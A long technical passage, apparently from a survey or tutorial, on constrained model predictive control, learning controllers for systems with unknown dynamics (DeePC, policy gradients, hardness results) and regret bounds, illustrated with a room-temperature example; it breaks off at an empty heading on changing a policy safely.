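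A one-hour plan is enough for the room. On the warm side, the program minimises 10u² + 3.70(x + u)² subject to x + u ≤ 0.6. Its solution is the law from the previous section: u = −0.27x when the limit is inactive and u = 0.6 − x when it is active. The multiplier of the active limit is 20x − 16.44, which is non-negative for x ≥ 0.822. At x = 0.822, both formulas give u = −0.222. The cold side is the mirror image, so the law has three regions in total.

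*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) includes an example with a second-order system, one limited input and a plan of two moves. Each move can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so there are nine combinations, and the control law has nine regions. Adding a limit on the state raises the number of regions to eleven.

The lookup is very fast for small problems. In *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025) tested a system with six states, one limited input and a horizon of five steps. Its ten inequalities allow 1,024 combinations of active limits, but only 63 correspond to a region. On a laptop, the lookup took about 0.001 milliseconds, compared with 0.790 for an iterative solver, and the compiled program occupied 93 kilobytes. Lookups also help in safety-critical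 code because they involve no division and the designer can work out the maximum number of operations in advance.

The difficulty is that m inequalities can be active in up to 2ᵐ combinations. Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, describe listing all the regions as exponential in both the number of states and the horizon. *Iteration-Free Cooperative Distributed MPC through Multiparametric Programming* (2024) also found exponential growth as the number of connected subsystems increased, even though each subsystem had its own controller.

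Arnström and Axehill (2024), in *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver*, search for regions by adding or removing one active limit at a time, which avoids error-prone geometric calculations. On 100 test problems, their program was about a hundred times faster than two established packages. But it still has to produce every region, and the controller still has to store them, so explicit MPC remains a tool for small systems.

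### Keeping a permitted plan available

A plan can respect every limit up to its last step and still lead to a state from which a violation is inevitable. This could happen with the earlier car, which is 10 metres from a wall but needs 12 metres to stop. Under full braking, it covers only 9 metres in the first second, so a controller with a one-second horizon would find a permitted plan. Less than a fifth of a second after full braking began, no permitted plan would exist.

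The usual remedy is to require the plan to end in a chosen set of states, called a terminal set. Every state in the set must satisfy the limits, and the set must be invariant under some known controller, meaning that the controller keeps the system inside it forever. For the car, the states with at least v²/12 metres left before the wall form such a set, because full braking keeps the car inside it. After one second of braking, the car in the example would be 1 metre from the wall at 6 metres per second, but it would need 3 metres to stop. The terminal condition rules out this plan and, more importantly, would have ruled out the earlier plans that led the car into this position.

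A terminal set guarantees that if a permitted plan exists at one step, another exists at the next. This property is called recursive feasibility. The controller can form the next plan by dropping the input it has just applied from the old plan and adding the terminal controller's input at the end. The new plan is permitted because the old one ended in the terminal set and the added input keeps the state there.

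The same construction also gives stability. If the terminal set is the LQR set and the terminal cost is x'Px, the cost of the shifted plan equals the cost of the old plan minus the cost of the step just taken. The new optimal cost cannot be higher than that, so the planned cost keeps falling until the state reaches zero. This holds from any permitted starting point, even when the horizon is too short for exact optimality.

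Practical controllers sometimes omit the terminal set. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC* (Wikner, Arnström and Axehill, 2026) uses the Riccati cost without a terminal set on a small drone. Its controller limits only the inputs, so a permitted plan always exists, but the stability proof above doesn't apply.

### Leaving room for disturbances

Recursive feasibility assumes that the next state is the predicted one. If a plan takes the state right up to a limit, even the smallest disturbance in the wrong direction will push the state past it. Robust MPC therefore imposes tighter limits on the predicted states, leaving a margin at each step for the largest error that disturbances could have caused by then.

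The required margin depends on how the controller would respond to errors. Suppose the room must stay within 1 degree of its target and the disturbance can reach 0.4 degrees each hour. Under a fixed heating schedule, the errors could add up to 1.2 degrees after three hours, so no schedule could guarantee the limit for that long. If the plan includes a correction of −K times the prediction error, the existing error is multiplied by 1 − K each hour before the new disturbance is added. The table shows how far the predicted temperature may then be from its target.

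| Correction gain | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | After 4 hours | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed schedule) | 0.60 | 0.20 | No room | No room | No room |
| 0.27 (LQR) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 | No room | No room |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A gain of 1 leaves the most room for the plan but requires the most effort, because the heating cancels each error within an hour. Smith's *Robust Model Predictive Control of Constrained Linear Systems* splits control between feedback and a plan in the same way for larger systems. Feedback keeps the state within an ellipse around the predicted state despite bounded disturbances, and the planned inputs move the ellipse towards the target.

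In *An explicit model predictive controller for constrained stochastic linear systems*, Desimini and Prandini let the program choose the correction gain instead of fixing it beforehand. Each planned input is a base value plus a weighted sum of the disturbances that will have occurred by then, and the program optimises the base values and weights together. It enforces the limits for the worst disturbances but minimises the average cost, so it guards against unlikely disturbances without letting them dominate performance. Dean and colleagues used the same kind of response to keep their problem convex, but an MPC controller recomputes the responses from each new state, so its overall law need not be linear.

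Robustness doesn't have to make the controller much more complicated. In Desimini and Prandini's two-state example, the explicit law had 9 regions for a horizon of three steps, 19 for five and 43 for eight. A controller that minimised the worst-case cost had 45, 71 and 147 regions for the same horizons, and the two behaved similarly in operation.

The truncated linear controller from the previous section is robust MPC with a horizon of one hour. It minimises 10u² + 3.70(x + u)² while keeping the predicted temperature within 0.6 degrees. This short horizon is safe for the room, but the car needs a longer plan or a terminal set.

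### Solving the program in time

A control input that arrives after its deadline may be worse than a simpler one that arrives on time. Many of the fastest solvers use an active-set method. They guess which limits are active, solve the resulting linear equations, then add a limit that the solution violates or remove one with a negative multiplier. The previous step's active set is usually a good first guess because consecutive plans differ little.

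In *DAOCP*, Zaupa, Erickson and Johansson (2026) use the Riccati recursion to solve the problem left by each guess one time step after another, which works because that problem is very similar to LQR. Solvers that work with the condensed program eliminate the predicted states first, as in the two-hour plan for the room. This gives fewer unknowns but dense matrices, which take a lot of computation for long horizons. For a robot with two states per input, keeping the states takes less arithmetic once the horizon exceeds roughly 11 to 13 steps.

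They tested their solver in a simulation of Atlas, a humanoid robot, using a linear model with 58 states, 29 inputs and a horizon of 30 steps. All four solvers ran on the same laptop:

| Solver | Method | Average time | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| qpOASES | Active set, condensed | 3.64 ms | 176.59 ms |
| HPIPM | Interior point, keeps the states | 1.75 ms | 4.99 ms |
| DAQP | Active set, condensed | 0.27 ms | 3.82 ms |
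| DAOCP | Active set, keeps the states | 0.03 ms | 1.08 ms |

The qpOASES result needs some caution because Zaupa and colleagues ran the solver with its default settings. *Real-Time QP Solvers* (2025), a review for walking robots, found that these defaults make qpOASES look unusable on condensed MPC problems, and that the solver's own MPC preset removes most of the difficulty. The time shown for each simulation step is also an average over 50 runs, so individual solves may have taken longer than the longest time shown.

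Graphics processors can handle programs with many more variables. *FAME-QP* (2026) reports a mean solve time, excluding setup, of 1.95 milliseconds in single precision and 5.01 milliseconds in double precision for random programs with 1,400 variables.

For a controller with a deadline, the longest solve time matters more than the average. In the Atlas test, DAOCP took 36 times as long on its slowest step as on its average step. Demanding commands also slow the solver. When Zaupa and colleagues commanded a simulated quadrotor to follow a path it physically could not fly, the average solve time rose from 0.08 to 0.28 milliseconds.

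The drone in Wikner and colleagues' experiment weighs 29 grams and carries a 168-megahertz processor. Its controller has 12 states, 4 inputs and a horizon of 15 steps, and must finish within 2 milliseconds. To find the longest solving time, the researchers divided the expected states into regions where the solver goes through the same sequence of guesses, and timed one state from each region. One such analysis involved nearly 1.2 million regions. Timing the same number of randomly chosen states missed the worst case and made the solver look fast enough when it wasn't.

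For a smaller set of states based on flight data, the longest time was 1.375 milliseconds, which met the deadline. The researchers then reduced the weight on effort to make the drone follow its path more closely. At the lowest weight they tried, the solver missed deadlines during a descent and the drone visibly undershot its target. The choice of cost weights can therefore determine whether a controller meets its deadlines.

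Another approach uses an algorithm with a known maximum number of iterations. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives one for programs in which each variable has only its own upper and lower limit. The number of iterations grows with the square root of the number of variables and doesn't depend on the data. The algorithm is five times as fast as their earlier one, which had the same kind of guarantee.

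Memory can also be a constraint. *Lightweight Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous Attitude Synchronization* (2026) found that DAQP and qpOASES were fastest for short horizons, but as the horizon lengthened, their compiled programs grew much more than that of OSQP, a solver for sparse problems. OSQP was also faster from 20 steps onwards.

### When no permitted plan exists

From some states, every input sequence breaks a limit. The car 10 metres from the wall is in such a state, and so is the unstable system if x = 6 and the permitted range is |x| ≤ 10. A solver can only report that the program has no solution, but the controller must still apply an input.

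Designers usually deal with this by making the state limits soft, with a penalty on the amount s by which the plan exceeds a limit. A quadratic penalty is almost zero for tiny violations, so the optimal plan will exceed the limit slightly even when staying within it is possible. A penalty proportional to s avoids this if its weight is larger than the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

In the room, the multiplier is 20x − 16.44, which is 3.56 when the room is 1 degree too warm. Any penalty above 3.56 per degree therefore makes the soft plan identical to the hard one from this state. From 2 degrees, the penalty must exceed 23.56. If the penalty is large enough for all the expected states, the soft controller matches the hard-limited one wherever a permitted plan exists, and elsewhere it finds a compromise that keeps violations small. Softening cannot shorten the car's braking distance, though, and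 input limits must stay hard because the actuator cannot exceed them.

### Nonlinear models and on/off decisions

If the next state depends nonlinearly on the present state and input, the planning problem is generally no longer convex, so a solver may miss the best plan. A common approach is sequential quadratic programming, which linearises the model around the current plan, solves the resulting quadratic program and repeats with the improved plan. To save time, some controllers run only one iteration per control step.

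This can be fast enough for flight. *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) reports a mean solving time of 0.31 ms and a maximum of 3.78 ms on a real quadrotor with a control period of 20 ms. State estimation and communication take additional time. These times were measured on particular flights, and a guaranteed maximum is harder to obtain. In *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model, usually with more states, to the nonlinear system and relax the problem so that they can use their solver, which has a guaranteed number of iterations. The time guarantee then covers the approximate problem, and the quality of the control depends on how well the linear model fits.

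On/off decisions cause a different problem, because the average of "on" and "off" is not an available choice. Ten switches over ten steps allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and solvers have to rule out most of them without checking each one. For a battery whose controller can switch individual cells in and out, *Reducing Combinatorial Redundancy in Mixed-Integer MPC via Ranking-Based Feasible-Set Restriction* (2026) reports that a standard solver explored up to 1,763 subproblems at one control step and took longer than a second on 5% of the steps. Ranking the cells and excluding redundant combinations brought 95% of the steps to within 75 milliseconds. The standard solver had a usable input at every step, so most of the extra time went into proving that the input was optimal.

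### What a state limit alone requires

None of these difficulties comes from a lack of data. When A, B and the limits are known, the optimal input solves a defined optimisation problem, and trial and error could at best approximate that solution. Data can still shorten the calculation, as when Wu and colleagues fit a linear model, but this is needed because of the nonlinear model and the deadline.

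Industry has long relied on constrained optimisation. Wikner and colleagues describe MPC as highly successful in the process industry, and Schaller and colleagues note that automatically generated quadratic-programming code guides and controls SpaceX's first-stage rocket landings. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) observe that engineers use MPC where measurements are scarce and a model suited to optimisation exists, and reinforcement learning where they can generate large amounts of training data. A limit on the state is therefore a reason to replace LQR with constrained optimisation, but is not by itself a reason to use learning.

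Reiter and colleagues also point out that MPC guarantees that the limits hold only for the system its model describes. Suppose the room is 1 degree too warm and the robust controller applies −0.4, which its model predicts will bring the room to 0.6. If a unit of cooling lowers the temperature by only half a degree, the room reaches 0.8, and a disturbance of 0.4 then takes it to 1.2 degrees, past the limit of 1.

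## What changes when the dynamics are unknown?

A controller that plans with a wrong model chooses wrong inputs, and when the state is near a limit, even a small input error can push it over. The designer can reduce the model error by collecting data, but informative data require varied inputs, which also push the state towards its limits.

### From a model error to a broken limit

In the insulated room, with a limit of 1 degree and disturbances of up to 0.4, an error much smaller than a halved b is enough to break the limit. Suppose the designer believes b = 1 but the true value is 20 per cent lower, at 0.8. When the room is 1 degree too warm, an input of −0.4 cools it only to 0.68 degrees too warm, and the largest disturbance then raises this to 1.08. If the disturbance stays at its maximum, the room settles at 1.1 degrees too warm under the truncated linear controller.

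An error in the other direction does no harm here. With b = 1.2, the same input brings the room to 0.52. Since the designer doesn't know the direction of the error, the input has to work for every b between 0.8 and 1.2. An input of −0.5 works because it brings the room to between 0.4 and 0.6, but it uses a quarter more cooling.

This remedy works only if the uncertainty about b is limited. When the room is 1 degree too warm, the controller must cool it by between 0.4 and 1.6 degrees. One input can do this for every candidate b only if all candidates have the same sign and the largest is at most four times the smallest. For an estimate of b = 1, that allows an error of up to 60 per cent either way.

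### Why some knowledge must come first

If the designer knows nothing about b, any heating or cooling could be far too strong. Doing nothing is also unsafe, because the worst disturbances would move the room 1.2 degrees away from its target in three hours. Dean and colleagues therefore start from a rough estimate of A and B with a bound on its error. They state that no safety guarantee would be possible without such knowledge.

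A controller already known to be safe can replace a model, but knowing that it is safe provides much the same information. If the designer knows that a gain of 0.5 keeps the room within its limit for all disturbances up to 0.4, then b must lie between 0.8 and 3.2, again a fourfold range.

A safe experiment can sometimes provide the missing information. Suppose b is either 1 or −1, because someone may have wired the heater backwards. When the room is 1 degree too warm, no input is safe for both values. When the room is at the target temperature, an input of 0.5 brings it to between 0.1 and 0.9 degrees above the target if b = 1, and to between 0.1 and 0.9 degrees below it if b = −1. The temperature after one hour therefore reveals the sign of b, and the room stays within the limit in both cases.

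The controller has to change its behaviour after the experiment. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, prove that if |a| is at least 1, no single linear controller can stabilise both systems of such a pair, even one that uses past states. Memory helps more when the uncertainty is about a. For two unstable scalar systems with the same b, one fixed gain can stabilise both only if their values of a differ by less than 2. A controller that also uses the previous state can stabilise both when the difference is up to 4.

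### Test inputs use up the safety margin

Records of a room under u = −0.27x cannot separate a from b, as the first section showed. The usual remedy is to add a small random test input to whatever the controller applies. After N hours, the typical error in the estimate of b is about

(standard deviation of the disturbance) / (standard deviation of the test input × √N).

Suppose the disturbance in the room is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4 and the test input is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 takes 6,400 hours, or almost nine months. Doubling the test input cuts this to 1,600 hours.

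Larger tests do not increase the total cost. By the regulator's surcharge formula, the tests add about 0.046 per hour in the slow experiment and 0.183 in the fast one, for a total of about 292 in either case. But larger tests leave less margin. In the fast experiment, the designer has to keep the planned temperature within 0.4 degrees instead of 0.6, because the test and the disturbance could push the temperature in the same direction.

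### Learning inside the limits, step by step

Dean and colleagues include the tests in the controller design. As with known dynamics, they optimise the closed-loop responses Φx and Φu instead of the gain. *System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) surveys this approach and shows that it covers every stabilising linear controller. Anderson and colleagues also note that older robust control theory could protect against model errors but, as far as they knew, had no bound on how much an error of a given size would degrade performance.

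The designer next tightens the limits to account for the errors in the estimates, ΔA and ΔB. On the real system, the error term ΔAx + ΔBu acts as an additional disturbance. Since x and u are responses to past disturbances, this term is at most some fraction τ of the largest total disturbance, D. If the system starts at the target and the original disturbances are at most σ, then D ≤ σ + τD, so D ≤ σ/(1 − τ). The designer enforces the limits for disturbances of this larger size. Starting far from the target requires a further margin.

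In the room, only b is uncertain. For any gain up to 1, the inputs that follow a disturbance together cancel it, so they add up to its size. A 20 per cent error in b therefore gives τ = 0.2, and the designer must plan for disturbances of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The smallest safe gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which is exactly the gain required for a room with b = 0.8.

The controller then adds a bounded random test input at each step, and the designer treats its effect as part of the disturbance. The test input cannot be Gaussian, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. After T steps, least squares gives new estimates of A and B. With n states and d inputs, their error is roughly proportional to √((n + d)/T), and it falls as the test input grows relative to the disturbance. The designer then repeats the optimisation with the better estimates and without the test input.

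Here is the same calculation for the room with different initial errors. The last two columns assume a gain of 1, which leaves the most margin for tests.

| Possible error in b | Smallest safe gain without tests | Hourly cost at that gain, if b = 1 | Largest safe test input | Hours until typical error is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.230 | 0.45 | 310 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.249 | 0.33 | 576 |
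| 40% | 0.67 | 0.327 | 0.14 | 3,136 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.587 | 0 | Never |

When b is known exactly, the safe linear controller has a cost of 0.217 per hour, so an uncertainty of 20 per cent adds 15 per cent to the cost. Greater uncertainty also makes learning slower, because it uses up margin needed for the tests.

Dean and colleagues simulated the method on a double integrator, a system in which the input changes the speed and the speed changes the position. The position and speed each had to stay between −8 and 8, and the input between −4 and 4, with disturbances of up to 0.1. The initial estimates of A and B each had an error of 0.1. The controller kept the system within its limits while adding test inputs of up to 0.5, and the estimation errors fell over time across 400 trials. With an error of 0.001 and no test inputs, the redesigned controller could start from states closer to the limits.

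They also bound how much model errors add to the cost, by comparing the best linear controller for the true system with one that must meet much tighter limits. In the double integrator, the tighter problem has no solution for errors of 0.05 or more, while for errors of 0.03 or less its solution costs almost the same as the optimum. These figures show where the cost guarantee applies. The learning controller was already safe with an error of 0.1, so they are not a threshold for safe operation.

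The method redesigns the controller once, after the experiment. Updating the controller continually would require a proof that each new one can safely replace the last, which Dean and colleagues leave for later work.

### Adaptive and learning-based MPC

Model predictive control solves a new problem at every step, so it can easily use a new model. The simplest way to make it robust is to treat the model error as an extra disturbance and bound it using the limits on the state and input. Dean and colleagues point out that this can behave strangely. If the room's heater has a maximum of 1, a 20 per cent error in b adds at most 0.2 to the disturbance, for a total of 0.6. If the maximum is 4, the total becomes 1.2, and the stronger heater makes the room appear impossible to control. A designer can avoid this by choosing a lower limit for the heater.

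Set-membership methods keep every model that is consistent with the data and the disturbance bound. If the designer knows that b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and an input of −0.5 takes the room from 1 degree to 0.12, the disturbance can account for at most 0.4 of the 0.88-degree drop, so b must be at least 0.96. The controller then needs an input of only −0.42 at 1 degree, instead of −0.5. A drop of 0.5 degrees would not have narrowed the range, because it is consistent with any b from 0.2 to 1.8. Least squares uses every hour of data, but its error bounds hold only with a stated probability.

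Another option is for the controller to use two models, a coarse one with fixed error bounds to enforce the limits and a learned one to predict the cost. A poor learned model can then increase the cost but not make the controller unsafe.

For nonlinear systems, the learned model may be a neural network or a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. *From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni et al., 2025) considers such controllers practical when a moderate amount of data is available, because they keep MPC's handling of limits and need less exploration than reinforcement learning. Their weakness, according to the paper, is that the model needs further adaptation when the system or its surroundings differ from those in the data. An error bound based on old data may also no longer hold.

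### Planning directly from recorded data

Data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC, skips the model and plans with combinations of past records. Suppose the log of the room contains two hours without disturbances:

- from 1 degree, an input of −0.5 led to 0.5 degrees
- from 0.5 degrees, an input of 0.25 led to 0.75 degrees

The room is now 1 degree too warm and should reach 0.6. Adding 0.9 times the first record to 0.2 times the second gives a record that starts at 1 degree and ends at 0.6. Combining the inputs in the same way gives −0.4, which is the correct input, without estimating a or b.

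This works because any linear combination of a linear system's trajectories is also a possible trajectory. Willems' fundamental lemma, published by Jan Willems and co-authors in 2005, gives a condition under which one record is enough to produce all of them. As *RDS-DeePC* (2025) explains, a record from a system with n states yields every trajectory of length L if its input is persistently exciting of order L + n. This means that no fixed linear formula gives one input from the others in every window of L + n consecutive steps. The original result also requires the system to be controllable.

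For a system with n states and m inputs, and trajectories of L steps, the record must have at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 steps, which is 51 for two states, one input and 24-step trajectories. DeePC needs varied inputs, just as identification does. If the room's second record had also followed u = −0.5x, no combination of the two would have produced an input of −0.4 from 1 degree.

With clean data from a controllable linear system, DeePC and MPC solve equivalent problems, according to *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021). In that case, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues argue that working directly from data may be better in general, because identification minimises prediction error, and the model that predicts best may not give the lowest control cost.

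Noise weakens that argument. Suppose a disturbance of −0.1 had affected the second record, so that the room ended at 0.65 degrees. The combination of records that seems to bring the room to 0.6 now gives an input of −0.375, which actually brings it to 0.625. A disturbance of 0.4 then takes it past the limit. *Robust Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2021) calls performance with noisy data a key question for the field. A common remedy is to penalise large weights on the records and allow small mismatches with recent measurements, but the designer must then choose the penalties.

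Longer records help average out noise but make the program larger. In the example with 24-step trajectories, the minimum record gives 28 unknown weights, and a record of 1,000 steps gives 977. Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues list slow computation and memory use among the method's main drawbacks and review several ways to compress the data. They also report successful uses on quadcopters, robotic arms and soft robots.

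*Fast-DeePC* (2026) recommends DeePC where operating data are plentiful but identification is hard because of strong nonlinearity, many states or expensive experiments. Strong nonlinearity is the weakest of these reasons, because the lemma behind DeePC covers only linear systems. If no suitable data exist, *Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control* (2025) pairs DeePC with a safeguarding controller, which supplies the prior knowledge and keeps the system within bounds while the data accumulate.

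### Policy search without a model

Policy-gradient methods are a common form of model-free reinforcement learning. A basic one adds random noise to the inputs and shifts the gain towards the changes that seemed to reduce the cost. The effect of any one input or disturbance is hard to infer from the cost of a trial, because that cost depends on many of them.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the expected excess cost of several methods after N trials of T steps each. They used a simple family of unconstrained problems in which the input has no cost and can cancel the predicted state completely at each step. The policy-gradient methods subtract different baselines, or reference costs, to reduce noise. The last column shows the ratio for 10 states, 3 inputs and 20 steps, ignoring constant factors.

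| Method | Excess cost grows like | Relative to fitting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a model, then compute the gain | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | T²dn³/N | 40,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | Tdn²/N | 200 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage baseline | d²n/N | 3 |

The small gap in the last row understates the model-free method's disadvantage, because Tu and Recht supplied the method with the advantage function, which gives the effect of each input on the expected future cost. In practice, the learner would have to estimate this function from data. They also proved that, on this family, no method that chooses linear gains and adds noise can improve on the nd/N scaling.

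Policy-gradient theory has advanced since then. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) lists earlier results that reduced the number of interactions needed to come within ε of the optimal cost from about 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε. At the 1/ε rate, a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires about ten times as much data, rather than 100,000 times as much. The paper's own algorithm achieves this rate with high probability and uses a small, nearly constant number of interactions for each update.

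Li and Xie argue that model-free learning can improve the policy from the start, without a long period of data collection and computation. But their main setting has no disturbances after the initial state, and they note that a fixed number of sufficiently varied interactions then identifies A and B exactly. Their problem also has no state constraints, and their algorithm starts from a stable policy because an unstable one has infinite cost and its gradient gives no direction for improvement.

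### Systems that are expensive to learn

Finding a first stabilizing controller can be the hardest part. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that any algorithm that starts without one can incur a control cost that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, even when there are no disturbances and each state variable has its own input.

One example is the system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a large random n × n matrix. A controller that knew A could bring the state to zero in one step. A controller that doesn't know A learns only what A does to the states and inputs it has already tried. Each new state has a component in an untried direction, and with high probability the squared length of this component at least doubles at every step for the first n/8 steps. For n = 160, the cost reaches about 500,000 from a starting state of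 length 1.

Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm that comes close to this lower bound. It applies exponentially growing inputs, so that their effects are much larger than those of the disturbances, and then uses the estimated model to bring the state back down. This experiment would be unacceptable on a system with state limits. Chen and Hazan leave open whether smaller inputs could achieve a similar result.

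*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty of learning to systems with few inputs and many states. In one example, the input enters at the end of a chain and loses strength at every link. The state at the far end doesn't settle on its own, and stabilising it requires knowing whether the last link pushes it up or down. If each link halves the signal and the input has unit variance, learning to stabilise every system in the class with 95% confidence takes at least 243 steps for a chain of 5 and almost 250,000 for a chain of 10.

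The controllability index is the number of steps the inputs need to reach every part of the state. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows at most exponentially with this index, provided the links have a minimum strength. Learning is therefore manageable for a system with many states if the inputs reach all of them in a few steps. Prior knowledge can also help a great deal. In their example, an engineer who knows from physics which way the last link pushes has already solved the problem.

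Identifying a system accurately isn't always enough to stabilise it. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) constructs pairs of systems that differ by a tiny amount in one entry of B but share no stabilising gain. In its simulations, the amount of data needed to find a stabilising gain in 90% of runs grew exponentially with the number of states, even though only that entry was unknown and the data were easy to fit. Later work by Zeng and colleagues shows that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both systems in such a pair, but not both versions of the chain with opposite signs.

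These are worst cases and don't mean that a typical machine with ten states needs millions of samples. But they apply to every algorithm in the stated class, including reinforcement learning, so using a model-free method does not avoid them.

### When unknown dynamics favour reinforcement learning

When the dynamics of a nearly linear system are unknown, the evidence favors fitting a model over using model-free reinforcement learning. Fitting a model uses the data more efficiently, and the model's error bounds can be turned into safety margins. Model-free learning becomes more attractive when a model is difficult to use in a planner, even if data are plentiful.

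Contact favours policy search, which can average over many noisy trials without differentiating the dynamics. When a robot's foot touches the ground, the forces change abruptly, so a linear model fitted just before the contact is wrong just after it. A planner also has to decide which contacts to make and when, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Other non-smooth effects, such as gears with play or parts that stick and then slip, favour policy search for the same reason, although a planner can cope if there are only a few known modes.

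Linear models become very large when the measurements are camera images. A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, so a linear model from one image to the next would have 100 million coefficients. A neural network can learn to map images directly to control inputs. If it can instead extract a few useful quantities, such as an obstacle's position and speed, MPC can use them to compute the control inputs.

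The amount of data a method needs matters less if there is a good simulator, because millions of trials are practical to run and crashes do no damage. But a simulator is a model, so the dynamics are known in a form that is easy to run and hard to optimise over. Reinforcement learning is then a way of using that knowledge.

| Approach | Data it needs | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, then plan | One varied record: at least n + d steps without noise, more with it | Nearly linear behaviour or a known physical structure |
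| Adaptive or learning-based MPC | A rough model with error bounds, then operating data | Slowly changing systems, or one poorly known part |
| DeePC | At least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 varied steps, kept for planning | Nearly linear behaviour, little noise and costly identification experiments |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Many trials, usually simulated | Contact, non-smooth dynamics, image inputs and a good simulator |

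A policy trained in a simulator may still be unsafe on the real system. If the simulated room has b = 1, even a perfectly trained policy may apply −0.4 when the room is 1 degree too warm, and a real room with b = 0.8 can then reach 1.08 degrees too warm. A policy trained on rooms with b between 0.8 and 1.2 could learn to apply −0.5 instead, but the designer would first have to know that range.

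## How much performance is lost by learning inside the bounds?

A controller that learns while it runs costs more than one designed with the true A and B. It pays for test inputs, for wider safety margins and for decisions based on poor estimates. Regret measures this extra cost over T steps:

Regret(T) = total cost of the learning controller − T × J,

where J is the average cost per step of a comparison controller that knows the dynamics. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

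### The comparison controller

Regret depends on J, the cost of the controller used for comparison, so a theorem about regret is hard to interpret without knowing which controller that is. In the insulated room with a limit of 1 degree and disturbances of up to 0.4, the best safe linear controller has a cost of about 216,700 over a million hours. The truncated linear controller, which corrects the LQR input whenever the forecast would leave its bounds, has a cost of less than 201,000. A learning controller with a total cost of 210,000 would therefore have a regret of about −6,700 against the first and more than 9,000 against the second.

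Growth rates also hide constants and logarithmic factors. Leaving those aside, the common rates mean the following.

| Rate | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Average loss per step | How much longer to run to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 0.032 | 16 times |
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 | No length is enough |

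### Without limits, √T is the best possible rate

Even without limits, a learner cannot just use the controller that looks best. As the first section showed, records of a room under u = −0.27x look the same whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 0.865 and b = 0.5. In the second room, the best gain is only 0.13, and a gain of 0.27 raises the cost 14% above the minimum. A learner that settled on 0.27 there would never detect the mistake from its data, and would add about 24,000 to the total cost over a million hours.

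The cost of the test inputs that prevent this determines the rate. By the regulator's surcharge formula, tests with variance s² add 13.70s² to the cost each hour, or 13.70s²T over T hours. They reduce the squared error in b to roughly σ²/(s²T), where σ² is the variance of the disturbance. Because the cost is flat near the best gain, the hourly loss from a slightly wrong gain is proportional to this squared error, so the loss over T hours is a constant divided by s². Larger tests increase the testing cost but reduce the loss from the wrong gain. The sum is smallest when s² is proportional to 1/√T, which makes both amounts proportional to √T. In the room without limits, tests that shrink over time at the best rate give a regret of roughly 0.6√T. Over a million hours, that is about 600, compared with a total LQR cost of 197,400.

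*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proved that no algorithm can do better in general. For almost any system and any algorithm, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √(d²nT), where n is the number of states and d the number of inputs. The proof uses families of systems like the two rooms, which behave identically under one gain but need different gains. The result ruled out other researchers' conjecture that, because the cost is strongly convex, regret could grow as slowly as a power of log T.

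The same paper shows that a simple method achieves the rate. The learner fits A and B by least squares, applies the regulator computed from those estimates, adds random noise to the control input, and refits each time the amount of data doubles. More sophisticated exploration could improve only the constants and logarithmic factors.

The lower bound also applies to constrained problems. Schiffer and Janson point out that a problem with very loose constraints is practically unconstrained, so no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than √T for all constrained problems.

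### Estimation errors cost more at a limit

Limits make √T regret harder to reach because they increase how much an estimation error adds to the cost. If b might be 1% lower than its estimate of 1, the smallest safe gain in the room rises from 0.400 to 0.404, which adds about 0.001 to the hourly cost. Without the limit, a 1% error in b would add less than 0.00001.

The relative difference in performance loss between constrained and unconstrained learning grows as the learner improves. Without constraints, the best gain is at the minimum of the cost function, where the function is flat, so a tenfold smaller error reduces the performance loss a hundredfold. With constraints, the limit keeps the best safe gain at a point where the cost function slopes. Any extra safety margin moves the controller up that slope, so a tenfold smaller error reduces the loss only tenfold.

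### Changing a policy safely

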